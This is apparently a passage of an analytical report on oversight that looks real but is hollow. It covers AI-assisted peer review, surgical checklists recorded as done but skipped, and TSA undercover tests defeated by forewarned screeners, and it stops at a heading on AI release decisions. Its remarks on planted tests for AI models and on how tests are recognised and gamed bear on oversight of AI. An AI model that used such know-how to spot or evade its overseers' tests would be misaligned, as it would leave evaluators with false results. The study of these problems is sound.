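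Even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote a review, not how carefully the reviewer read the paper. A ban on AI-generated text would stop a reviewer who uploads the paper to a model and pastes in the result. It would not stop one who studies the paper for a day and asks a model to tidy her notes, or one who writes three vague sentences by hand without opening the paper.

Some evidence suggests that machine help makes reviewers more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. If so, a conference could end up with more written criticism and fewer rejections.

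### The ICLR experiment with automated feedback

For its 2025 conference, ICLR tested a more modest use of AI, in which people wrote the reviews and received AI feedback on them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system of five cooperating language models to help reviewers make vague criticisms more specific, find passages in the paper that might answer their questions, and rephrase unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve reviewers' existing objections, not to suggest new ones, and reviewers could ignore the feedback.

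The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and kept 22,364 as a control group. Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, reviewers updated 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, or about 2.4 per updated review.

Reviews in the feedback group grew by an average of 21 words and those in the control group by 7, so the feedback added about 14 words. Reviews grew by 80 words when reviewers updated them after feedback, but that is weaker evidence of the system's effect, because reviewers chose whether to update and more organized reviewers were more likely to do so. Machine learning researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the updated reviews as clearer and more informative, which is better evidence of improvement than the added length.

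Reviewers who received feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors and were more likely to change their scores afterward. The people who made the acceptance decisions couldn't see the feedback. A changed score shows that a reviewer was willing to reconsider, but not that the conference accepted better papers. Showing that would require a separate measure of paper quality, and reviewers don't supply a reliable one. When NeurIPS sent papers to two independent committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

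### What a count is worth when objections are cheap

The ICLR system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents to process each review. At a similar price, a release board required to record six objections a quarter could meet that target for a few dollars without any member reading the evaluation results.

Counting objections used to work, to the extent that it did, because a reviewer normally had to read something before she could object to it in detail. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful, and 90% of careful reviewers file at least three specific objections, compared with 20% of careless ones. The numbers are invented. The chance that a reviewer with three objections is careful is then

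$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If the careless reviewers start using a language model, and 90% of them also file three objections, the chance that a reviewer who files three is careful falls to 50%. A manager would have guessed the same without counting objections. This can happen without anyone becoming less careful, because the count no longer distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones.

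The length of an objection is also an unreliable sign of real scrutiny, and so is its specificity if people judge only by how detailed it sounds. Before language models, a reader could often recognize a lazy review by its vagueness. At a 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, authors flagged 12.9% of their reviews as poor, mainly because of vague, surface-level criticism. A model can make such criticism specific without anyone checking whether it is true. If a company board wants its minutes to show that a proposal was challenged, a model can also write both the objection and the reassuring answer.

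A target based on software that scores objections would encourage the same behavior. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that any quality signal a machine can detect becomes something to optimize once it affects which papers get attention. Authors will shift effort from things the software can't measure, such as better theory, to whatever it checks. Some researchers want to keep AI reviewers out until they can resist gaming, but Hullman thinks no such reviewer is possible. She wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to show and how it should affect the decision, so that others can dispute it.

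### When nobody holds the objection but it is right

An objection can be correct even if a machine wrote it. If a model correctly reports that a test used the wrong version of the software, the test is invalid, and the board benefits from knowing. Anthropic's automated code reviewer caught bugs that capable engineers had missed, and its lack of conviction was no reason to ignore them.

This argument is most convincing for facts that somebody can look up. Hullman considers current AI systems well suited to finding plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials. A fake citation is a problem no matter who or what finds it, and a person can confirm it in a minute. A release board could similarly use a model to check whether the scores in a safety report match the test logs. Hullman objects to moving from such checks to judgments about which work is valuable. She also doubts that showing human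 reviewers a list of machine-detected flaws and letting them decide is enough, because the list already steers their attention.

A long list of objections can also cause a board to miss the serious ones. Suppose a model writes 40 objections to a release, of which two are serious, and the board has time to investigate ten. If it picks them at random, the chance that it investigates at least one of the serious two is about 44%, and the chance that it investigates both is about 6%. Ranking the objections by seriousness would help, but if the same model ranks them, the board depends on that model's judgment. If the model is closely related to the one under review, it may overlook the same flaws, and the board has even less protection when a model has also drafted the safety evidence. Asking for the three strongest objections, with the evidence for each, would be better than asking for a complete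 list.

Someone also has to pursue the objection, because the model won't follow up after posting its 75 words. If a board member checks the model's claim, believes it, and refuses to approve the release until the developer answers, her dissent is authentic even though a machine wrote the first draft.

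## Surgical safety checklists: completed on paper, skipped in the room

Ticking a box takes even less effort than asking a language model for an objection. Surgery is a good place to study checklists because hospitals around the world use versions of the same one, researchers have measured whether patients do better with it, and some hospitals have filmed their staff using it. The films show that staff often record steps as done after skipping or rushing through them. Yet some hospitals that introduced the checklist carefully had fewer deaths and complications.

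### Three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, and the surgical team stops three times to go through them.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anesthesia | At least a nurse and an anesthesia professional | The patient's identity, consent, operation and marked site; a working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; allergies, airway problems and the risk of heavy bleeding |
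| Time out, before the first incision | The entire team | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and operation; the difficulties each profession expects; antibiotics given within the past hour, if needed; scans on display |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | The nurse, surgeon and anesthesia professional | The operation as recorded; the count of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

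The team is supposed to say the checklist items aloud. If a surgeon says she is about to remove the left kidney, a nurse who has just read "right" on the consent form can stop her, but the nurse has no such chance if someone silently ticks the box. Speaking aloud matters more for some items than for others. A sponge count can be correct whether or not anyone announces it, but if the anesthetist is worried about the patient's heart and doesn't mention it, the surgeon can't plan for it.

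### Eight hospitals, then a province

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

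The study had no control group, so something else could have improved at the same time. The researchers kept it under a year to make that less likely. They also considered whether staff did better because they knew someone was watching. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because colleagues were listening too.

Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, but at individual hospitals the number of steps completed was a poor guide to how much patients benefited. At one site the share barely moved, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six before or after, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The drop at the second site is easier to explain,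 because the share of patients there who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. The drop at the first may reflect better teamwork, which the researchers couldn't measure, or something unrelated to the checklist.

Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale, and from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist, and covered more than 200,000 operations. Hospitals reported using it in 98% of operations. The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

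The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a near-halving of deaths, as in the earlier study, is unlikely. The four high-income hospitals in that study had a smaller fall in deaths, from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

Critics replied that Ontario had hardly tested the checklist. The 98% compliance figure was self-reported, they said, hospitals had handed out educational material but given no formal training, and three months was a short time. These points are reasonable, but anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying that people didn't do it properly. Settling the matter requires measuring what teams do in the operating room separately from patient outcomes, and Urbach and colleagues had only the hospitals'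 own compliance figures.

### Comparing the record with the operation

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations from 2021 in a gynecological operating room in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The hospital had expanded the checklist to 28 items, which appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked them off. On average, the records showed 89% of items as completed. On the video, staff performed 47%, counting an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right point in the operation.

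According to the records, the team introduced themselves in 43 operations, but the video showed introductions in three. Nurses recorded a sign-out in 42 operations, but only 36 had one.

Readers can calculate from the published totals how often nurses ticked an item when somebody had said it and how often they did so when nobody had.

| Item | Ticked when spoken | Ticked when not spoken |
|---|---|---|
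| Team introductions | 3 of 3 | 40 of 42 |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 29 of 31 | 12 of 14 |
| Anesthesia staff's expected critical events | 9 of 10 | 31 of 35 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 3 of 5 | 28 of 40 |

For these four items, the tick is almost useless for judging whether anyone spoke, much like the approval in a hollow review. The records were more reliable for the basics. At the time out, every team confirmed the patient's identity and the operation aloud, and every record showed it.

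The patients were probably safer than the 47% suggests. Staff sometimes checked an item without saying so, and the researchers counted it as missed, which is why the pulse oximeter check appears in 36 records but on only one video. Staff also counted the instruments and announced the count in every operation, but often too early to qualify. Even so, the teams missed much of the conversation that the checklist is supposed to produce. The study covered only one room and mostly planned daytime operations.

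Levy and colleagues had found a wider gap at a children's hospital in 2012. The hospital recorded the pre-incision part of the checklist as complete in all 142 operations the researchers observed, but the teams performed an average of only four of its 13 items. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (AHRQ PSNet, 2012), a summary on a US government patient safety website, notes that Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. In a later study by other researchers, trained observers found that teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases (AHRQ PSNet, 2016).

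*Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* reports that teams usually did the checklist's sign-in, which belongs before anesthesia, after the time-out. In most cases, a nurse assistant handed the form to the nurse anesthetist, who filled it in without the rest of the team.

Records can also leave out work that staff did. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in a hospital in Santander*, a Colombian study, found that some surgeons filled in the form mechanically, while some anesthetists checked the patient carefully but left the boxes blank. An auditor who saw only the forms would have marked the anesthetists down. In Copenhagen, every team confirmed the patient's identity at the sign-in, but six records didn't show it.

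### How a skipped check becomes a completed one

In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014) asked Canadian hospital staff how checklists come to be completed on paper but skipped in the room. They interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and nine anesthetists in 2011, including 17 people in Ontario, where hospitals were already reporting their checklist figures. Only 51 of the 913 people they invited took part, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

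Most interviewees said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. When the review starts, the surgeon is usually still outside the room, or inside but talking about something else. A nurse is supposed to lead the review, but the surgeon outranks her, and some surgeons refused to take part. She also has to fill in the record. She can delay the operation, record a gap she may have to explain later, or tick the box. One surgeon said that "nurses are biased to mark it complete", because otherwise the manager will ask why the operation went ahead.

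Recording rules can raise the completion figure without anyone lying. Some hospitals recorded the whole checklist with one box, or used one box for each pause, rather than one for each item. Another surgeon said that "if some part of the checklist were done then it's considered complete". Under that rule, the checklist would be recorded as complete even if the team confirmed only the patient's name.

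Some hospitals then compiled these records into audit reports for staff and managers, weekly in some places and yearly in others. A manager reading a report sees how many boxes nurses ticked, but usually wasn't in the room to see what happened. A few hospitals also sent observers, and some interviewees wanted random audits by people from outside the operating room.

The interviews don't show that publishing the figure caused the false records, although Goodhart's law would predict that publication makes the figure less reliable, and the surgeon's remark about managers fits that. Several people complained that nothing happened to teams that ignored the checklist, so the pressure on nurses may have been fairly mild. Nobody had compared Ontario's records with what happened in its operating rooms before the figures became public either, and the records may have been just as inaccurate then. Copenhagen's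 records may be inaccurate mainly because ticking every box on a screen is quicker than remembering which items somebody mentioned.

### The case for the checklist

The best evidence that the checklist works comes from a trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Haugen and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), introduced it to groups of surgical units in random order and used the units still waiting for it as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Because the order was random, the result can't be explained by keener units choosing to start first. Staff unavoidably knew when they had begun using the checklist.

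A smaller study was designed to separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training that comes with it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) reports that patients had adverse events in 23.6% of earlier operations, 15.9% after team training alone, and 8.2% when the trained team also used a checklist. The last group had only 73 operations, so the difference between training alone and training with a checklist could easily be chance. Among the trained teams, those that used the checklist may also have been more careful.

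In a study of ordinary practice in South Carolina, researchers invited every hospital in the state to join a twelve-step program for introducing the checklist, and the 14 that took part performed about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to Becker's ASC's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*. Mathias (2017) reports that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at those hospitals, while at the other 44 it rose from 3.5% to 3.71%. In Medical Xpress (2017), the surgeon Atul Gawande, who also worked on the eight-hospital study, said that checklists won't save lives if teams treat them "as just ticking a box".

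These figures may partly reflect self-selection, since a hospital that volunteers for a twelve-step safety program is probably trying to improve in other ways too. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), the study behind the figures, partly addresses this problem. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the program, and the researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals. The 14 hospitals are therefore unlikely to have simply been better all along or already improving faster. They could still have been about to improve anyway, perhaps because a new chief of surgery had arrived and enrolled them in the program.

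The study also grouped hospitals by whether they had completed the program. Finishing the program's twelve steps takes cooperative surgeons and managers who stay interested, and both might reduce deaths even without a checklist. The comparison is therefore good evidence about hospitals able and willing to finish such a program, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government ordered the other 44 to use the checklist, which is closer to what Ontario did.

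Joining a safety program doesn't guarantee that a hospital's results will improve. In *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, Roybal, Tsao and colleagues cite Keystone Surgery, a checklist-based program in Michigan that reduced neither complications nor deaths.

AHRQ PSNet sums up the evidence as favorable in randomized trials and mixed in clinical practice, which seems fair. Abbott and colleagues pooled 11 studies in 2018 and found that patients whose teams used a checklist had about 25% lower odds of dying, but cautioned that hospitals that routinely use one may give better care generally. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review by Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, adds that acceptance of the checklist remains limited in developing countries, where it may help most. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths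 was clearest at the poorer sites.

### What makes teams use it

Some of the benefit in the eight-hospital study came from changes that didn't depend on anyone paying attention during a checklist pause. Three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. A hospital that only adds a form to its records doesn't get this improvement.

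It also helps to decide who leads each part of the checklist. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a study in which each team member led the part closest to their own job. When the surgeon had led the whole checklist, teams completed every item 54% of the time. After the change, this rose to 97%, and it was still at that level 18 months later. In Copenhagen, by contrast, gynecologists took part in only two of the 45 sign-ins.

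Several researchers who had worked with Levy later reported on an attempt to fix the problem at a children's hospital. The hospital asked staff to help adapt the checklist, defined what each item required and standardized how teams carried it out (ECRI, 2014). Adherence rose from 30% of operations to 96% over two years. Trained observers measured adherence, so the rise is much better evidence of changed behavior than the same rise in ticked boxes would be.

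Adapting the checklist can also defeat its purpose. Many of the Canadian hospitals had changed it to fit what staff already did, including who had to be present and where each part took place. This removed some of the conversations the checklist was meant to start, and staff could complete it without changing how they worked. Whether an adaptation helps seems to depend on whether it still requires the professions to listen to each other.

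Hospitals have several ways to check whether that happens. Observers can use CheckPOINT, a 2023 tool described by Patient Safety Solutions, to assess how well a team delivers the checklist, who takes part and which items it covers. Salgado, Barber and Danic scored audio recordings instead, so no observer had to be in the room. Staff who know they are being observed or recorded can perform the checklist better than usual, but to do so they have to say the items aloud, and colleagues hear them. Staff in Copenhagen had consented to being filmed and still performed only 47% of the items, perhaps because the cameras had been there for nearly a year. An AI developer's release board could likewise be recorded going through its checklist, though the recording wouldn't show whether members had read the evidence beforehand.

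A hospital could also tie the time out to something the surgeon needs. If the nurse keeps the scalpel until the team has finished the time out, skipping the check delays the operation. The nurse would need the hospital's backing to refuse a surgeon who asks for the scalpel early, and many of the Canadian nurses didn't have that backing.

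## Airport screening: planted threats and forewarned staff

Watching an airport screener reveals much less than watching an operating room team go through its checklist, because an attentive screener and a distracted one both look at a monitor and let nearly every bag through. Most screeners will never meet a real bomb, so their record of catching bombs doesn't show how well they screen. Governments therefore plant fake threats and count how many the screeners find. The count is informative only if the screeners don't know when a test is under way, and in the United States they have sometimes known.

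The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, runs or oversees screening at about 440 American airports. Critics have long dismissed much of this work as security theater.

### What security theater means

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, coined the term "security theater" in 2003 and has since defined it in two ways. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by the designer's purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it by its effect, as measures that make people feel safer without making them any safer. A checkpoint that its designers meant seriously but that stops nobody is theater only by the 2009 definition. Both essays use the example of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the 2001 attacks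 with no bullets in their guns.

The 2007 essay partly defends security theater. Some hospitals put electronic tags on newborns that set off an alarm if anyone carries the baby out of the ward. About one American baby in 375,000 was abducted over the previous 22 years, so the tags prevented very little, but they were cheap and calmed parents whose fear was much greater than the risk. Schneier thought the troops were probably justified for the same reason. He defends such measures only if they bring people's feeling of safety closer to their actual safety. He wrote that politicians and companies usually use theater to make people feel safer than they are, and that it is mostly a bad trade-off.

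*Entries Tagged "security theater"*, on the blog Schneier on Security, includes Schneier's later essays. In 2022 he argued that easily forged vaccine cards were useful because a few cheats did little harm if most people complied. He contrasted this with catastrophic attacks, where security has to stop every attacker. In 2025 he and John Kelsey wrote that theater can be rational for the people who choose it, since an organization may need to convince regulators or a jury that it did everything possible. A company board might want challenge recorded in its minutes for much the same reason.

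One objection to the label "security theater" is that reassurance has real value. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a 2008 CNET article, criticizes Schneier for often writing as if psychology didn't matter, when many people would have refused to fly without visible checkpoints. Schneier had already conceded much of this in the 2007 essay. Deterrence is a stronger objection. Schneier wrote in 2018 that basic measures will deter or catch amateur terrorists, while professionals will find a way around even strict ones. If so, a checkpoint can make flying safer even if it fails most tests by experts, so a high failure rate doesn't prove that screening is theater.

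The label "security theater" can also apply to a single rule without applying to the whole checkpoint. Barry Popik's *Security Theater*, a collection of early uses of the phrase, includes a July 2007 report in which TSA chief Kip Hawley used it to describe taking away cigarette lighters, when the agency was about to lift its ban on them.

### Inserted images and undercover testers

In one kind of planted test, software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag, and the screener is supposed to flag it. Only the display changes, as with the dangerous command that Anthropic planted in Claude Code. In the other kind, an undercover tester carries a physical object, such as a disabled handgun or a simulated explosive, through the checkpoint.

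| | Inserted images | Undercover testers |
|---|---|---|
| What the result measures | Whether the person at the monitor recognizes a threat in a picture | Whether machines, procedures and staff together stop a threat |
| What it leaves out | Items hidden on the body, the hand search of a bag, and anything the X-ray fails to show | How well one screener performs over time, and often which part of the checkpoint failed |
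| How staff could pass without being vigilant | Memorizing the images | Finding out who the tester is, or when the test will happen |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both programs in 2016. TSA used the images to keep screeners attentive and to show them items they rarely see. Airport directors had to check the scores every month and send anyone below a secret target for more training. TSA replaced images that nearly everyone caught and reconsidered those that screeners often missed, in case they were unrealistically hard. These changes are sensible, but they make a score depend on the current images as well as on the screener.

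The scores were also incomplete, with nearly 14% of airports reporting none in fiscal year 2013. TSA blamed older machines that couldn't upload results automatically and software problems that had forced it to switch off the images on some new machines. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete scores and has since recorded that TSA carried out the recommendation.

Undercover tests are much rarer. TSA's main program ran about 6,500 a year, or roughly 15 per airport if spread evenly. With 15 tests, an airport that really catches 80% of threats could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100%. A director who compared two airports on one year's results would mostly see differences due to chance, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

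### The 2015 tests and later rounds

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had got fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department's Inspector General had run tests that April and May, and the official results are classified. According to the Government Accountability Office, the testers hid disabled handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies to test the body scanners and their software as well as the staff. Even an attentive screener can wave a tester through if the scanner raises no alarm, so the reported 96% failure rate isn't a measure of inattention. It also doesn't cover weapons in bags, and the testers presumably knew more about the checkpoint's weaknesses than most attackers would.

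Even so, three catches in 70 is a terrible result. If the attempts were a random sample of such attacks, the true catch rate would probably be between 1% and 12%.

The Inspector General reported another round of undercover tests in 2017. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* relays ABC's account of weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. ABC's source put the failure rate at around 80%. That may be an improvement on 2015, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the two rounds were equally difficult.

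The latest known round of tests is also classified. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators again exploited weaknesses in screening, and questioned whether TSA's scanners could detect threats in footwear after a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. CBS gives no failure rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* in which volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

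Some of these errors may happen because someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row can press the key before noticing the tool. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in a 2007 experiment, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct themselves.

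Wolfe's group explains most of the effect as a change in how much evidence people want before they say "yes". Signal detection theory gives a simple model of this. Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of danger that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for harmless bags and *d* for bags with a threat. She stops a bag when the impression is above a threshold *c*, so that

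$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi(d-c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If *d* is 2 and *c* is 1, she catches 84% of threats and stops 16% of harmless bags. If she raises *c* to 2, she catches 50% and stops about 2%. Her ability to tell the bags apart is the same in both cases.

Raising the threshold when threats are rare can be reasonable if the only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. In this model, that goal calls for *c* = 1 if half the bags hold a threat and *c* = 2 if about one in eight do. A higher threshold is a poor policy at an airport, however, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. Telling screeners to stop more bags would catch more threats but also lead to more needless searches.

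Wolfe and colleagues also found a possible remedy in 2007. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people keep a lower threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. They then tried this with 125 newly trained TSA officers, in a study published in 2013. The officers searched three sets of simulated bags in which at most 5% held a threat, then a set in which half did, with feedback, and finally another set with few threats. They caught a larger share of threats when threats were common, and did better in the last set than in the first three. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the officers always searched that set last.

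Inserted images might have a similar effect at a real checkpoint, since they make threats appear more often, but there is little evidence that they do. By 2015 TSA had been using the images for years, but the failures ABC reported don't show whether they helped, because the testers carried the weapons on their bodies, where X-ray operators wouldn't have seen them. The airports where TSA switched the images off might have provided a comparison, but TSA's undercover tests there were unreliable.

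### Forewarned by camera and by email

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) describes how staff defeated undercover tests at an airport where a private company did the screening under TSA supervision. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control center staff followed testers through the terminals on foot and with an extensive network of cameras, then sent each tester's description and location to the checkpoints before the tester arrived.

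Local TSA managers said they wanted to keep control of any breach. In February 2003, a breach emptied the airport's largest terminal and affected more than 40 flights, and a news crew then ran unauthorized tests. This is a reasonable motive for watching testers, but not for describing them to the screeners. The managers denied ordering the descriptions, but the contractor's staff gave evidence that a TSA manager had ordered them. The descriptions stopped after an employee in the control center refused to take part, but checkpoint supervisors continued to hear when tests were starting until January 2005.

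The best-known case began in April 2006 at Jacksonville, Florida, the third of 14 airports where the DHS Inspector General was testing security. Airport security staff identified the testers and warned colleagues elsewhere. On April 28, TSA's operations center sent the warning to about 388 TSA staff around the country under the title "Notice of Possible Security Test".

The message described a couple with a stack of fake IDs who tried to place fake bombs on aircraft. The woman, who was white, had an ID with a photo of an Asian woman. The couple had got through the checkpoint at Charleston, South Carolina, with a boarding pass whose date they had changed. A senior TSA official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. Nobody at TSA told the Inspector General, who still had 11 airports to test.

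In November 2007 Hawley told a House committee, "There's been no tip off, no cheating." Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reports that members of both parties questioned his account. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, accused the government of trying to cheat on its midterm exams and asked for an investigation.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that TSA had compromised the tests. TSA strongly disagreed, and some of its points were fair. The warning had started with airport police and other security staff outside TSA, and the tests mainly covered airports' access controls, which TSA doesn't run. The Inspector General replied that he had told TSA its screeners would be tested too. TSA also claimed that the duty officer had suspected people of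 posing as federal employees. The Inspector General found this hard to believe, because nobody had alerted the FBI, the air marshals or TSA's own intelligence staff, as they surely would have about people carrying fake bombs.

The Inspector General wasn't a neutral party, since he was judging interference with his own tests. But the text of the message and the number of readers are on record, and they support his main finding. The harm is less certain. At least four recipients worked at three of the airports still to be tested, so the message could have distorted the results there, but this doesn't establish that any screener caught a tester because of it. Failing to report the leak was arguably worse than the leak itself, because the Inspector General could have changed the testers or their methods if he had known.

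Testers can't keep a test completely secret. Someone carrying a realistic gun through an airport is in danger if the police don't know about it, so TSA's own undercover teams warn a few people just before they start. Word can also travel between airports. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reports that TSA stopped its practice of testing several neighboring airports at about the same time, after an investigation into tests at Jackson, Mississippi.

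### The familiar tester and the familiar bag

Screeners can be forewarned without a conspiracy if they recognize the person testing them. In the program GAO examined in 2016, local TSA staff ran the tests at their own airports and had to find people the screeners wouldn't recognize. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted found this difficult. One small airport used new hires, National Guard members and FBI staff. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests.

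TSA then set up headquarters teams to run the same tests as the local ones. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analyzed about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. In each of the three half-years, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of planted threats in local tests than in headquarters tests, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the two rates were similar.

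GAO's staff also watched tests at five airports. Screeners passed every local test the staff saw but failed many of the headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognized a test because the airport always used the same bag.

If screeners recognize even a minority of tests, the reported catch rate can be much higher than the real one. Suppose they catch 50% of threats when they suspect nothing and 95% when they know it is a test. If they recognize 40% of the tests, the airport will report a catch rate of 68%. These numbers are invented, but TSA was reporting local results to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance.

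From fiscal year 2018, TSA judged airport directors partly on whether their local test results were close to those from headquarters tests. This seems a better target than the catch rate, because a director gains nothing by inflating local scores alone. The target was meant to make directors keep local tests secret. A director could also close the gap by making local tests harder or by warning staff about the headquarters team, but GAO reports no case of either. The gap generally narrowed in early 2018, though it was still too wide.

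### Training for the test

Some of the advice in the April 2006 message was good. Staff who check the dates on boarding passes more carefully will also stop a real attacker who has changed one, whereas looking out for a particular couple only helps to catch the testers. Most training for a test mixes these two kinds of knowledge, and both raise the score.

Pass rates on screeners' yearly certification exams are also hard to interpret. In 2015 TSA began allowing up to two practice runs before the graded attempt at some practical tasks, and split the exam across the year. Pass rates improved. TSA had made the changes because screeners said anxiety was affecting their performance, so the new scores may be more accurate, or people may just do better at a task they have recently rehearsed. Pass rates had dropped in 2010 for a reason unrelated to skill, when TSA's own staff took over grading from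 a contractor and were less flexible.

TSA's inspection office, which runs separate undercover tests, takes several precautions against forewarning. It chooses airports at random, has specialists at headquarters build the test items, and tests several checkpoints at once. The team then leaves, because it assumes that news of a test will reach the other checkpoints. If a screener has already faced the same item, the office discards the result. Anyone who plants flaws in the safety evidence for an AI model would need similar precautions.

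### What happened to the results

A screener who fails an undercover test must stop doing that task until she has had more training. After the 2015 tests, TSA retrained its screeners with an eight-hour course, which about 98% of them had completed by the end of that fiscal year. That completion rate doesn't measure whether the training helped them catch more threats.

Some results did change how screening works. In early 2016 TSA reviewed its undercover tests and tried a new procedure at many airports, having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA adopted the procedure nationwide, a change that didn't depend on screeners trying harder.

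Other findings went unresolved for years. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) concluded that TSA could do more to fix the weaknesses its tests revealed. In 2015 TSA created a formal process for fixing them, and its inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities, three of them directly about checkpoint or baggage screening. By September 2018 TSA had closed one, after the office responsible changed its policy. Some had gone months without anyone in charge of them.

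Testers were also supposed to record why a screener had failed, choosing among lack of knowledge, lack of skill, and not giving the task enough importance. The headquarters testers GAO spoke to all defaulted to the same cause once they had ruled out the other two. Those entries then became data for deciding what training screeners needed.

A test has to be kept secret before it is run, but keeping the results secret can make them useless. According to CBS News, DHS restricted a key finding from the most recent tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The Inspector General repeatedly asked for permission to discuss it with TSA. By March 2026, nearly five months after his report, he had received no formal response to its recommendations, although the former Homeland Security secretary had testified that the department had carried out all of them.

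## Release decisions at frontier AI developers

When a frontier AI developer considers releasing a model, its own staff test it, an internal committee reviews the results and the company's executives decide, often with a launch date approaching. By contrast, the Inspector General who tested airport checkpoints didn't run them. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses or is required to publish. In 2026 developers announced decisions to withhold or delay models as well as release them, and governments began asking for proof that somebody had reviewed the models properly.

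### How OpenAI and Anthropic approve a model

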